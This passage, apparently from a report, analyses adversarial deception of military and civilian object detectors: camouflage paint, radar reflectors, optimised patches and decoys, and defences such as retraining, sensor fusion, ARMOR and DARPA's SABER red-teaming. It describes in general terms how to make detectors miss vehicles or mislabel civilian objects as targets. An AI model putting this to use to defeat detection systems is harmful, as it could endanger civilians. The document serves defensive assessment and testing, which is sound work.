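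The stripes also aren't an adversarial patch, because nobody appears to have optimised them against a model. Researchers have designed camouflage that way, but mostly digitally. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits pictures of vehicles so that detectors do worse while the vehicle blends into its surroundings. It doesn't model the vehicle's 3D shape, the material or changes of viewpoint, all of which matter when a drone circles a real truck. The Voronoi study limits its patterns to a fixed palette close to real camouflage, but tests them as clothing on people in digital images.

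No one has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), a Ukrainian drone commander says that the paint "will not prevent us in any way" from destroying the trucks, but he gives no figures and has a reason to discourage the other side. A Russian blogger also doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms. Video of a burning striped truck would show only that the paint doesn't always work, since trucks that a drone overlooked don't appear in strike footage. Ukraine could measure the effect by running its detectors on recordings of striped and plain trucks from the same roads, at the same distances, but it has little reason to publish the results.

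Branka Marijan of the Centre for International Governance Innovation told France 24 that striped paint would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on thermal cameras. A person watching the video would also notice a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera.

### What ordinary camouflage does to a detector

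The closest measurement comes from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. None of this camouflage was generated by attacking a model.

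They also tried two ways of preparing the detector. In one, they drew black bars across some training pictures to imitate partly hidden vehicles. In the other, an AI image editor added realistic camouflage to the training pictures. The table gives mAP averaged over increasingly strict overlap thresholds:

| Test photographs | Original training | Black bars added | AI-made camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|
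| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

The score for all camouflage isn't an average of the three rows below it, because mAP ranks the boxes from all the pictures together.

Unfamiliar camouflage lowered the detector's score by about 30 points. Stein and colleagues say that the main difficulty was telling similar vehicle types apart, so the drop doesn't mean that the detector missed a third of the vehicles. Most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. The study doesn't cover long-range drone images, in which vehicles would be harder to find at all.

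The multi-spectral result is probably the most relevant to painted trucks. Like paint, this camouflage changed the surface texture but left the vehicle's outline largely intact, and it lowered recognition performance by only about 11 points. Foliage and netting, which hide edges and break up the outline, lowered it much more. The comparison with paint is rough because high-contrast stripes may disturb the outline more than multi-spectral camouflage does. It also rests on 69 photographs of four vehicle types.

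### How long a paint scheme lasts

Humphreys told RFE/RL that any particular paint job would work only briefly, because Ukraine would retrain its detectors on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Russia would then change the paint, and the cycle would repeat. The swirling pattern may already be one such change.

To retrain a detector, its operator has to notice the problem, obtain pictures of the new pattern, label them, train the model, check the result and load the new model onto the drones. Zhang and colleagues at RAND write that updating a model against one specific attack is often trivial once someone has detected it, and they estimate that distributing a software update takes hours. Noticing the attack can take much longer, but conspicuous paint greatly shortens that step. Photographs of the trucks were on social media within days.

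Getting training pictures may not be a serious obstacle either. Stein and colleagues made their camouflage images by editing the 360 photographs they already had, and the best training mixture contained 1,080 edited pictures. The detector never trained on a photograph of real camouflage. The method failed only for multi-spectral camouflage, which the image editor couldn't draw convincingly from a written description. After the researchers adapted the editor with 14 photographs of the real material, the score on multi-spectral camouflage rose to 76.5. It rose to 79.8 when half the training mixture was synthetic, but that version did worse on camouflage overall, at 64.9. Zebra stripes should be easier to describe, although nobody has published a test.

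Painting a pattern on vehicles is slower than copying new software to detectors. If a force paints 25 trucks a day and the other side updates its detectors at the end of day 14, 350 trucks will carry the pattern by then. They will have had between 0 and 13 days of protection, or 6.5 on average, assuming the pattern worked at all. To switch to a new pattern, the force would have to repaint them all.

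A weakness in the argument is that retraining may repair only part of the damage. In the TNO tests, the best training mixture recovered 13 of the 30 lost points. Newdick reports a related objection from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, that programmers could spend a great deal of time on each new pattern and gain very little once the next one arrived. A force that gives every truck a different pattern would make this problem worse.

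A defender can respond by training the detector on disguise in general. In the TNO study, training with black bars, which don't resemble any real camouflage, raised the scores by 4.5 points for foliage and 8.1 points for netting. It lowered the score for multi-spectral camouflage, so general training isn't a complete answer. A drone could also be trained to detect the stripes themselves, as Newdick suggests, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, and the paint would then help the drone identify its target.

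Each of these fixes can create false alarms. De Cubber says military detectors have to stay narrow so that a model trained to find military buses doesn't also label school buses as military. Marijan warns in the Modern Ghana copy of the France 24 article that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. An operator should therefore test a retrained model on ordinary civilian traffic as well as on striped trucks before loading it. Because this testing takes time, a force under pressure to restore its detection rate may be tempted to skip it.

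### Tyres on aircraft wings

The trucks had a precedent in the old tyres that Russia began laying on parked bombers and strike aircraft around August 2023. A satellite image from that month shows a Tu-95 at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. Newdick writes that his publication suspected the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera view with a stored image of the target.

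In September 2024, Moore said in a discussion of AI and data that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of what Russia intended. Moore's remark is good evidence that a US military technologist considered the effect real, but she didn't say how often recognition fails, and her remark doesn't establish that a missile ever missed an aircraft because of tyres.

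A parked aircraft is easier to disguise than a moving truck. The crew can leave tyres on it for weeks, and a weapon will usually approach from above, so the view is fairly predictable. Tyres also break up the wing's outline, which paint may not do. But the countermeasure is much the same. Anyone with a recent satellite photograph can add the tyre-covered aircraft to the stored images or the training data. If the aircraft hasn't moved, a missile that flies to known coordinates doesn't need to recognise it.

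### Why radar needs a different kind of deception

Painted stripes have no effect on radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from pulses that a moving aircraft or satellite sends towards the ground and receives back. Objects that return a lot of energy look bright, whatever colour they are painted. To alter the image, an attacker has to alter the returning signal, either with an object that reflects the pulses strongly or with a transmitter that sends false ones.

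Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in a simulation. They used a public collection in which radar images of ten types of military vehicle had been set into larger background scenes, and trained a detector to locate each vehicle and name its type. They then calculated how a reflector would appear and added it to the images:

| Condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
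| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The random placement served as a control and showed that bright spots elsewhere in the scene didn't distract the detector, so the reflectors worked by covering up the vehicle's own radar signature. This is closer to ordinary concealment than to an adversarial patch. The researchers also searched for the most damaging positions for three reflectors in a few images, and found that the reflectors did the most harm when concentrated near a single vehicle.

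Retraining removed almost the whole effect, a much better recovery than in the TNO tests. The task was easier, though, because the detector was retrained and tested on the same kind of reflector in the same central position. The result doesn't show how well the detector would do if an adversary moved the reflectors or added more. Zhang and colleagues didn't test larger reflectors, which they expect could obscure a scene completely. As in the TNO study, the fall in mAP doesn't measure how many vehicles were hidden.

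Even a reflector that defeats the detector has a serious drawback for the side using it, because it shows up as a bright spot in radar images. Analysts know that such spots are likely to be man-made, and simple software can find them without AI. A cluster of them may prompt the other side to send a camera for a closer look.

Transmitters are potentially more dangerous because they exploit the way radar works rather than a weakness in the recognition model, so their false pulses can hide an object from human analysts as well as from software. However, they require very accurate tracking of the radar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, digital attacks aside, AI recognition doesn't appear to give an enemy new ways to deceive a radar in practice. One simulation with one detector is narrow evidence for that conclusion, but the reasoning about conspicuous reflectors doesn't depend on the particular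 numbers.

### Four things a deceiver might want

Most of this evidence is about hiding. An army could also want the software to report something false, and the evidence for each goal is very different:

| Goal | Output that serves it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a vehicle | No box, or one below the threshold | Ordinary camouflage lowers mAP in photographs, and reflectors do in simulation. No published measurement for the striped trucks |
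| Pass a military vehicle off as civilian | Any civilian label | Chosen labels in digital tests on other subjects. No published field case |
| Make decoys look real | A military label on a worthless object | Armies use decoys, but RAND left this goal untested |
| Make a protected object look like a target | A military label on, for example, an ambulance | Hypothetical |

Making a detector classify a military vehicle as civilian is a targeted attack with many acceptable labels, such as "lorry", "van" or "bus". A military truck and a civilian truck differ in colour, markings and a few fittings, so changing the label should be easier than making the detector report nothing. But using an ordinary civilian truck achieves the same result against both software and people, and requires no knowledge of the model. An optimised pattern would therefore be worth the effort only on vehicles that have no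 civilian version.

Militaries used decoys long before AI. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A good decoy also fools people, so it doesn't need an optimised pattern. AI makes a difference because software can flag decoys faster than people can examine them.

Suppose a detector flags 10 real trucks and 30 decoys on a stretch of road, each drone costs $6,000, and every drone reaches its target. If operators attack everything, they use 40 drones to hit 10 trucks, or $24,000 per truck. If they recognise 24 of the decoys and leave them alone, they use 16 drones, or $9,600 per truck. Careful review therefore cuts the cost by 60% in this example. To be worth building, a decoy only has to fool a busy operator who looks at it briefly.

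*Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) describes deception as an emerging primary task for the army's uncrewed systems.

The last and most alarming goal in the table is to make a detector label an ambulance or a school bus as a military vehicle, perhaps to provoke an attack and blame whoever carried it out. No public case or field test of this appears to exist. The turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle shows that such an error is possible, but RAND's drone trial with a Jeep suggests that it would be hard to cause from the air. The same error is more likely to happen by accident, which could occur as in Marijan's example of a civilian logo that resembles a newly learned pattern.

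### What this means for the duty to verify

International law already addresses mistakes of this kind. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether a place such as a school is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not.

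A detector's label can be a reason to look at an object, but a force that knows how patterns and retraining can corrupt labels would find it hard to argue that the label alone is enough. If live video is available, a person can check it and catch a wrong label, because a pattern that misleads a detector normally leaves an ambulance recognisable to a human as an ambulance.

That advantage disappears if the operator can't see the target properly. The speaker in Martyshchenko's report praised AI for marking a target from a kilometre away, when the operator couldn't yet see it. An operator who approves the strike at that point has seen the box on the screen but hasn't checked the object inside it. To do that, the operator would need to look again as the drone gets closer, and would need a working connection and the power to call off the attack.

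The Hornet's reported "choose-and-forget" attack makes the operator less likely to check the target again. RFE/RL notes that it could let one person oversee several drones at once. An operator who has moved on to the next drone won't notice that the first one is diving towards an ambulance. An assessor should ask how large the target appears on screen when the operator approves a strike, how long the operator has to decide, and whether the drone breaks off or continues if it loses the connection after approval.

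## Ranking deployments by exposure and choosing safeguards

An operator who can't fix every weakness has to rank them by exposure, which is how much harm a realistic attacker could do to a deployment despite all its other checks.

### Six questions and a score

The assessment can start from the four questions that Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend: whether the attacker wants to interfere, what they could plausibly do, what it would cost them, and what the defender could change in response. Although written for the US military, the questions suit an airport or a school equally well.

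It is also worth asking which checks come after the model, because they determine whether a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. How fast the operator could notice an attack and retrain the model matters too, because that limits how often the attacker can repeat the attack.

The answers depend on what the attacker wants, so the assessor should go through the questions once for each goal. A simple score then combines them:

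exposure = chance of an attempt × chance of success × chance that later checks fail × harm

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. All the numbers in this road camera example are invented. The success rates for the first two goals come from the imagined field test with 40 passes.

| Goal | Attempt within a year | Success | Later checks fail | Harm (0–100) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
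| Hide a truck | 20% | 35% | 50% | 100 | 3.5 |
| Have a truck reported as a bus | 5% | 2.5% | 50% | 100 | 0.06 |
| Create phantom trucks | 30% | 80% | 10% | 10 | 0.24 |

The scores serve only to rank the goals. Operators rarely have a sound basis for the first column, so they should check how large an error would change the ranking. Here, hiding a truck stays at the top unless its score is about 15 times too high relative to the score for phantoms. A ranking with a smaller margin would deserve less trust. Operators should also keep the harm column visible next to the total, because a very unlikely disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same total.

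The score also shows how much a defence against patches could achieve. In the field test, a plain poster hid the truck in 15% of passes. If a defence made the optimised patch no more effective than a poster, the score for hiding would fall from 3.5 to 1.5, but no lower, because the attacker could still use a poster.

### Attacks that go on until someone notices

The score covers a single attempt, but a successful attacker will probably try again. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, where a side gained an advantage by being quicker to notice that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. For AI, they estimate that a software update takes hours and training personnel takes weeks.

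Missed detections usually take longer to notice than phantom detections. Phantoms also help the defender recover, because each one leaves a flagged image. Zhang and colleagues point out that the defender could immediately use these images as training data.

Suppose an attacker tries once a day and a fix takes 10 days once the operator knows about the problem. If the operator notices hidden trucks after 60 days, the attacker gets 70 attempts. At a 17.5% chance of beating both the camera and the later checks (35% × 50%), about 12 trucks get through. If the operator notices phantoms after one day, the attacker gets 11 attempts, and about one phantom gets past the later checks. Spot checks that found the hidden trucks after 10 days instead of 60 would reduce the number that get through from about 12 to between 3 and 4, without any change to the model.

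### How much a second check helps

Take a detector that misses 5% of trucks on an ordinary day and 60% when they carry a patch. The share that gets past two checks is the share the first one misses, multiplied by the share of those that the second one also misses. These figures are invented too:

| Second check | Missed by both, no patch | Missed by both, with patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
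| A reviewer who sees only alarms | 5% | 60% |
| An independent weight sensor that misses 10% | 0.5% | 6% |
| A second camera with a similar model | 2.5% | 48% |

The reviewer does not reduce misses because a missed truck never reaches the reviewer's screen. The weight sensor reduces misses tenfold in both columns, but the system with the sensor still misses slightly more trucks under attack than the camera alone misses without one.

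The second camera is much less useful because the two tend to fail together. In this example, on an ordinary day it misses half of the trucks that the first camera misses, and when a patch is present it misses 80% of them. A second model could easily behave this way if it shares training data or a base model with the first.

A supplier's miss rate for the second check alone isn't enough to determine the combined miss rate. A sensor that misses 10% of all trucks could miss the same ones as the detector. With patches in use, the combined miss rate would then be 10% instead of 6%. Without patches, it could be as high as 5%, in which case the second check catches no trucks that the detector missed. Testers therefore need to record both checks' results on the same passes.

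### Comparing the four kinds of deployment

Most parts of the score have no published figures, so a comparison of real deployments has to be mainly qualitative. Gun detection and military recognition have two rows each because the most serious errors in each go in opposite directions.

| Deployment and error | Who might try | Evidence of success | Checks behind the model | Harm if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
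| Baggage X-ray, missed weapon | A smuggler, who may find ordinary concealment easier | Strong fall in mAP on real scans, but with researchers' own detectors and no count of missed weapons | An officer, if officers see every image | A weapon gets through |
| Gun cameras, missed gun | Someone already inside with a gun | No published test on a gun detector | Witnesses. Reviewers see only alerts | A slower response to a shooting |
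| Gun cameras, false alarm | Anyone with a convincing lookalike | A real false alarm with no attacker involved | Reviewers, unless someone acts without them | Armed police confront a harmless person |
| Maintenance, hidden fault | Usually an intruder in the plant's network | Digital tests only, which hid few faults | Other sensors, fixed inspections, mechanics | Anything from a stopped line to a failed engine |
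| Military, hidden vehicle | An opposing army | Ordinary camouflage lowers mAP. RAND's patches failed above about 100 feet | Other sensors. Reviewers may see only detections | A missed target |
| Military, civilian object labelled as a target | Someone trying to provoke a strike | No published case | An operator who looks again before the strike | Civilian deaths |

For attacks that make a detector miss a threat, the most exposed deployment is probably an X-ray lane where officers see only images that trigger an alarm. The evidence from physical tests is strongest there, and nobody looks at a bag that the detector has cleared. The same scanner is much less exposed if an officer inspects every image.

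Military searches that rely on a camera alone come next. An attempt is close to certain in wartime, and analysts may never see what the software misses. But patches have worked poorly at long range, and netting or foliage may work just as well. Missed guns rank lower because a patch would gain the attacker only a delay. Hidden faults in machinery come last if the attacker is an outsider, but they would rank higher if an intruder already controlled the sensor data.

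Gun-detection cameras rank first for exposure to false-alarm attacks, because these attacks need little skill and an accidental false alarm has already led police to handcuff a student. Mislabelling a civilian object as a military target could do far more harm, but there is so little evidence on how likely anyone is to attempt this or succeed that any score would be mostly guesswork.

### Combining sensors

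Sensor fusion combines the findings of several sensors or models into one judgement. Zhang and colleagues recommend it because a printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on radar or on a system that intercepts radio signals. Clothing that Long and colleagues tested in 2025 fooled both visible-light and infrared detectors, so Zhang and colleagues' 2022 statement that attacks were limited to one kind of sensor no longer fully holds. Fooling a camera and a radar together would still be much harder.

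The benefit depends on the rule for raising an alarm. This table assumes three independent sensors, each of which misses 10% of targets and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes. A patch then raises one sensor's miss rate to 60%.

| Rule for an alarm | Missed, no patch | Missed, one sensor fooled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 0.1% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 12% | 0.7% |
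| All three | 27% | 68% | 0.01% |

An "any one" rule gives the best protection against misses, but an attacker who can make one sensor report a phantom sets off the alarm every time. Under the two-of-three rule, the same attack would set off the alarm only about 10% of the time. An operator worried about both misses and false alarms could use "any one" to trigger a closer look and "two of three" to trigger a forceful response.

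Fusion can also fail through bad design, without an attacker. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the official accident report that the car apparently trusted each sensor's detections as they came in instead of combining them.

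In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

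Zhang and colleagues add that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. They recommend that a system keep a running model of the objects around it and match each new detection to those objects, regardless of the detection's current label.

The crash also suggests that the effect of a label change depends on how the system uses labels. A patch that only makes a truck's label flicker between "truck", "car" and "bus" doesn't help anyone past a barrier that stops all vehicles. But if software resets its tracking whenever a label changes, the same flicker could prevent it from following the truck at all. The crash is evidence of how fusion can fail, but the RAND study includes no experiment in which a patch attacked a fused system, so the case for fusion rests on reasoning about how sensors differ.

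### Retraining and spare models

Retraining is the standard defense against a known attack, and its results vary widely. It restored nearly all the performance lost to simulated radar reflectors, but only part of that lost to camouflage and to adversarial objects in baggage.

Developers can also prepare for attacks with adversarial training. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite a case where adversarially training a detector lowered its mAP on ordinary images by 36%. They also tried adversarial training with the few hundred images a new camera site might provide, but it was so unstable that they left out the results.

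Zhang and colleagues tested a defence against theft of a model's weights. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and deploys one. If someone steals its weights, the defender replaces it with a spare. The attacker has full knowledge of the stolen model but can use it only as a surrogate for the replacement.

In their test on small photographs, a model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy under a black-box attack, while models trained on a third of the data kept only 10% to 12%. A white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, reduced the original model's accuracy to 8%. Under constant attack, splitting the data would therefore improve accuracy only if the chance of theft were above roughly 60% to 80%, even if the stolen model were replaced immediately. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise splitting the data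 only when a white-box attack is very likely.

The same experiments suggest an easier defence. The operator could train a spare model with a different architecture on all the data, which would take extra training but avoid dividing the data. A stolen model would then be much like the surrogate in the test where the attacker had the training data but the wrong architecture, and accuracy was 16%. RAND didn't test this defence, and all these accuracies are too low for practical use, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison on a real system.

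The team also tried scrambling each picture in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, but the model's accuracy fell by 20% because this kind of network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels.

### Looking for the patch itself

A defender can train a second detector to find patches instead of making the original detector more robust. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, pasted ten published patches into 1,667 satellite images at random sizes and positions. He trained a patch detector on 80% of these images and validated it on the rest. On a separate set of 1,029 images, the detector had an F1 score of 0.999.

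The test images contained the same ten patches as the training images, so the result shows only that software can recognise patches it has already seen when they are pasted into a picture. Van Etten calls these ten "legacy patches" and leaves stealthier designs for later work.

*ARMOR* reports a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues tried PAD, a defence that looks for suspicious regions without having learned particular patches and covers them before the detector analyses the picture. In one example with two patched cars, an enhanced version of PAD found only one of the patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch was covered. They suspect that a smooth patch looks fairly normal beside cluttered areas such as construction sites.

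Such a tool may be more useful for alerting a reviewer than for covering the patch. If it reports "unusual pattern on this vehicle", it can send the reviewer a picture they would otherwise never see, so they can catch what the detector missed. Advertisements, murals and logos would also trigger alerts, and the operator would have to measure how many of these the cameras produce.

HEART, the testing library described in IBM's guide, also covers simpler clean-up methods, such as compressing or smoothing the image before analysis. Wang and colleagues found that one compression method, SHIELD, worked well against random patches but gave little protection against optimised ones. Compression removes the fine detail in random patches, but designers make physical patches smooth so that they still work when printed and seen from a distance.

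### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular result. For patches, those limits usually include a maximum size. Unlike ordinary tests, the proof covers every pattern within the limits, including those nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover a patch that exceeds them.

If a guarantee covers patches only up to a fixed share of the image, it protects against a patch of a given physical size only beyond a certain distance. For example, if the limit is 2% and a panel on a truck fills 2% of the image at 20 metres, the guarantee would lapse once the truck came closer. At 10 metres the panel would fill about 8%, because halving the distance doubles both its width and its height in the image. A buyer should ask what patch size the guarantee assumes, convert it to metres at the nearest working distance,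 and ask whether the proof allows more than one patch.

Wang and colleagues say certified defences for detectors are rare. One of them, ObjectSeeker, is meant to stop patches from hiding objects, but they say it fails against multiple patches or a large one. It does not guarantee protection against patches that make a detector assign a label the attacker chose or report an object that isn't there.

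Randomised smoothing, another certified method, runs the model on many noisy copies of each image and combines the answers. Its proof covers small changes spread over the whole image, so it doesn't address patches. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests, even a random patch cut the average confidence for cars from 0.91 to 0.46. Smoothing can also need thousands of runs per frame. At 187 milliseconds per image, the slowest detector in the 2025 X-ray comparison would need about three minutes per bag for a thousand runs.

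### ARMOR

ARMOR, published in August 2026, is a way to train a detector to find patched objects with few labelled images. The researchers tested it on cars seen from above. Their main experiment used 780 training images and 63 test images of the street that Du and colleagues filmed in Adelaide.

Training has three stages. The detector first learns from ordinary pictures of the site. It then learns from pictures in which everything outside the labelled cars is black and each car carries a patch of random pixels. This is meant to teach it to rely on the car itself and to tolerate the car being partly covered. The third stage mixes ordinary and black backgrounds, because a detector trained only on black backgrounds reports many objects that aren't there. All three stages need only the box labels that any detector needs.

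The table gives the detector's average confidence for the cars that were present. The usual threshold is 0.50. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary further training on pictures of the site.

| Test | Undefended | Fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Street, digital patch designed against the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
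| Blurred model cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Blurred model cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The printed-patch result is impressive for so little data, but 0.75 is an average score, not a detection rate. If the scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation of 0.23 would still put about 14% of the cars below the threshold. The printed patch's designers also didn't know about the defence. Wang and colleagues did test patches designed against ARMOR, but only in digital images. The most effective of several variations lowered ARMOR's average score to 0.48, just below the threshold. That is a better guide to the worst case than the 0.62 in their main results.

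ARMOR also did well on drone footage of a car park. Against a patch made for the undefended model, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.55 for fine-tuning and 0.04 for no defence.

ARMOR's main drawback was its low confidence when motion blurred the vehicles. Wang and colleagues tested this by filming three palm-sized model cars, because driving real ones fast in a small area would have been unsafe. Without a patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, far below that of the other two detectors. They suspect that training a detector to focus on the car itself makes it more sensitive to blur that changes the car's appearance. An operator watching fast traffic should therefore include blurred vehicles in the training data, or at least test for the problem.

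### Matching safeguards to the attacker's goal

Most of the evidence on safeguards concerns attacks that make a detector miss an object. ARMOR's tests, for example, covered only attempts to hide cars from detection, so they don't measure protection against attacks that produce a label the attacker chose. Some entries in this table are therefore inferences from how a safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Missed objects | Chosen wrong labels | Main cost |
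|---|---|---|---|
| A different kind of sensor | Helps if either sensor can raise the alarm | Helps if a disagreement leads to a check | Hardware, and more false alarms |
| Human review of alarms | No help | Helps only if the chosen label raises an alarm | Staff time |
| Random checks of cleared images | Finds a pattern of misses over time | Finds these too | Staff time |
| Retraining on a known patch | Helps against that patch | Should help against that patch | Someone has to notice it first |
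| Spare models | May weaken an attack built on stolen weights | Probably the same, but untested | Lower accuracy if the data is split |
| Patch detector | Helps against familiar patches | Should help equally, since it ignores the label | False alerts, weak against new designs |
| Certified defence | Helps within the stated limits | Only if the proof covers labels | Computing time |
| ARMOR | Helped in digital and physical tests | Untested | Lower confidence on blurred objects |

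The operator can use the score to compare safeguards. In the invented example, hiding a truck scored 3.5. Training that reduced the patch's success rate from 35% to 20% would lower the score to 2.0. An independent weight sensor that missed 10% of trucks would lower it to 0.35, and would also work against posters and tarpaulins. Hiring more people to review alarms would leave it at 3.5. The weight sensor looks best for this goal, but the operator should recalculate the phantom score before buying it, because a second source of alarms will add false alarms too.

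### Who tests deployed systems

The most ambitious public effort is SABER, run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It is building a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to reveal its weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place under laboratory conditions, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

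RAND found that hiding attacks pose less risk than academic research implies, but it tested public models and simulations. DARPA is concerned with complete systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, so its concern is compatible with RAND's finding.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) outlines nine months of exercises against a self-driving ground vehicle, followed by nine months against a drone. The red team can combine physical objects such as patches with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the team will work with different levels of knowledge about the target, from full access to almost none, and will have to consider several sensors at once. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian, the programme's manager,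 says that earlier work has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

SABER judges an attack by its effect on the mission, not by mAP. For the ground vehicle, the main measure is average speed. The red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the θ weights add up to 1. If attacks slow a vehicle from 20 km/h to 12, P is 0.6. With T and C both at 0.5 and equal weights, R is about 1.9. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack gives a higher R.

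Including time and cost is a good idea because it answers RAND's question about what an attack costs the attacker. However, the slides appear to contain two mistakes. They list the drone's performance under attack as its mission failure rate, which would lower R as the attack improved, so the formula needs the success rate. They also call 1/R a proxy for security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks become more dangerous.

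DARPA awarded several SABER contracts in 2026. BAE Systems won $3,888,370 on 1 February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May and is leading the work on physical-world attacks. DARPA says in its FAQ that it wants to assess vulnerabilities and will only share feedback with the teams whose systems it attacks, so SABER isn't a defence programme, despite the wording of some announcements.

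No results from SABER appear to be public. BAE's contract runs until 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026). If preparation began with that contract and took the planned four months, the ground-vehicle tests would have begun in June 2026 and would end in February 2027. Some of the work is secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the most useful findings may never reach civilian operators. A separate DARPA programme, GARD, is developing ways to evaluate attacks on vision models, according to *White paper* (2026).

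Civilian operators can begin with HEART, which runs white-box patch attacks on images. The related library ART also supports black-box attacks and video. Sample size matters when testing. In IBM's guide, a PGD attack lowered a model's accuracy by 15 percentage points in a run with 50 images and by 6 points in a run with 100. PGD alters the whole image, so neither figure measures vulnerability to patches. IBM also lists reasons a patch attack may fail, including incompatible data and a badly placed patch. A tester who sees no effect should rule these out before concluding that the model is robust. Digital tests also can't replace field tests.

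MITRE, a US research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Testers can use it to check a plan for gaps and to describe findings in common terms. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), for instance, presents a testing tool that automatically matches its findings to ATLAS and other frameworks. A match identifies the kind of attack, but the assessor still has to estimate how likely that attack is to succeed at a particular site.
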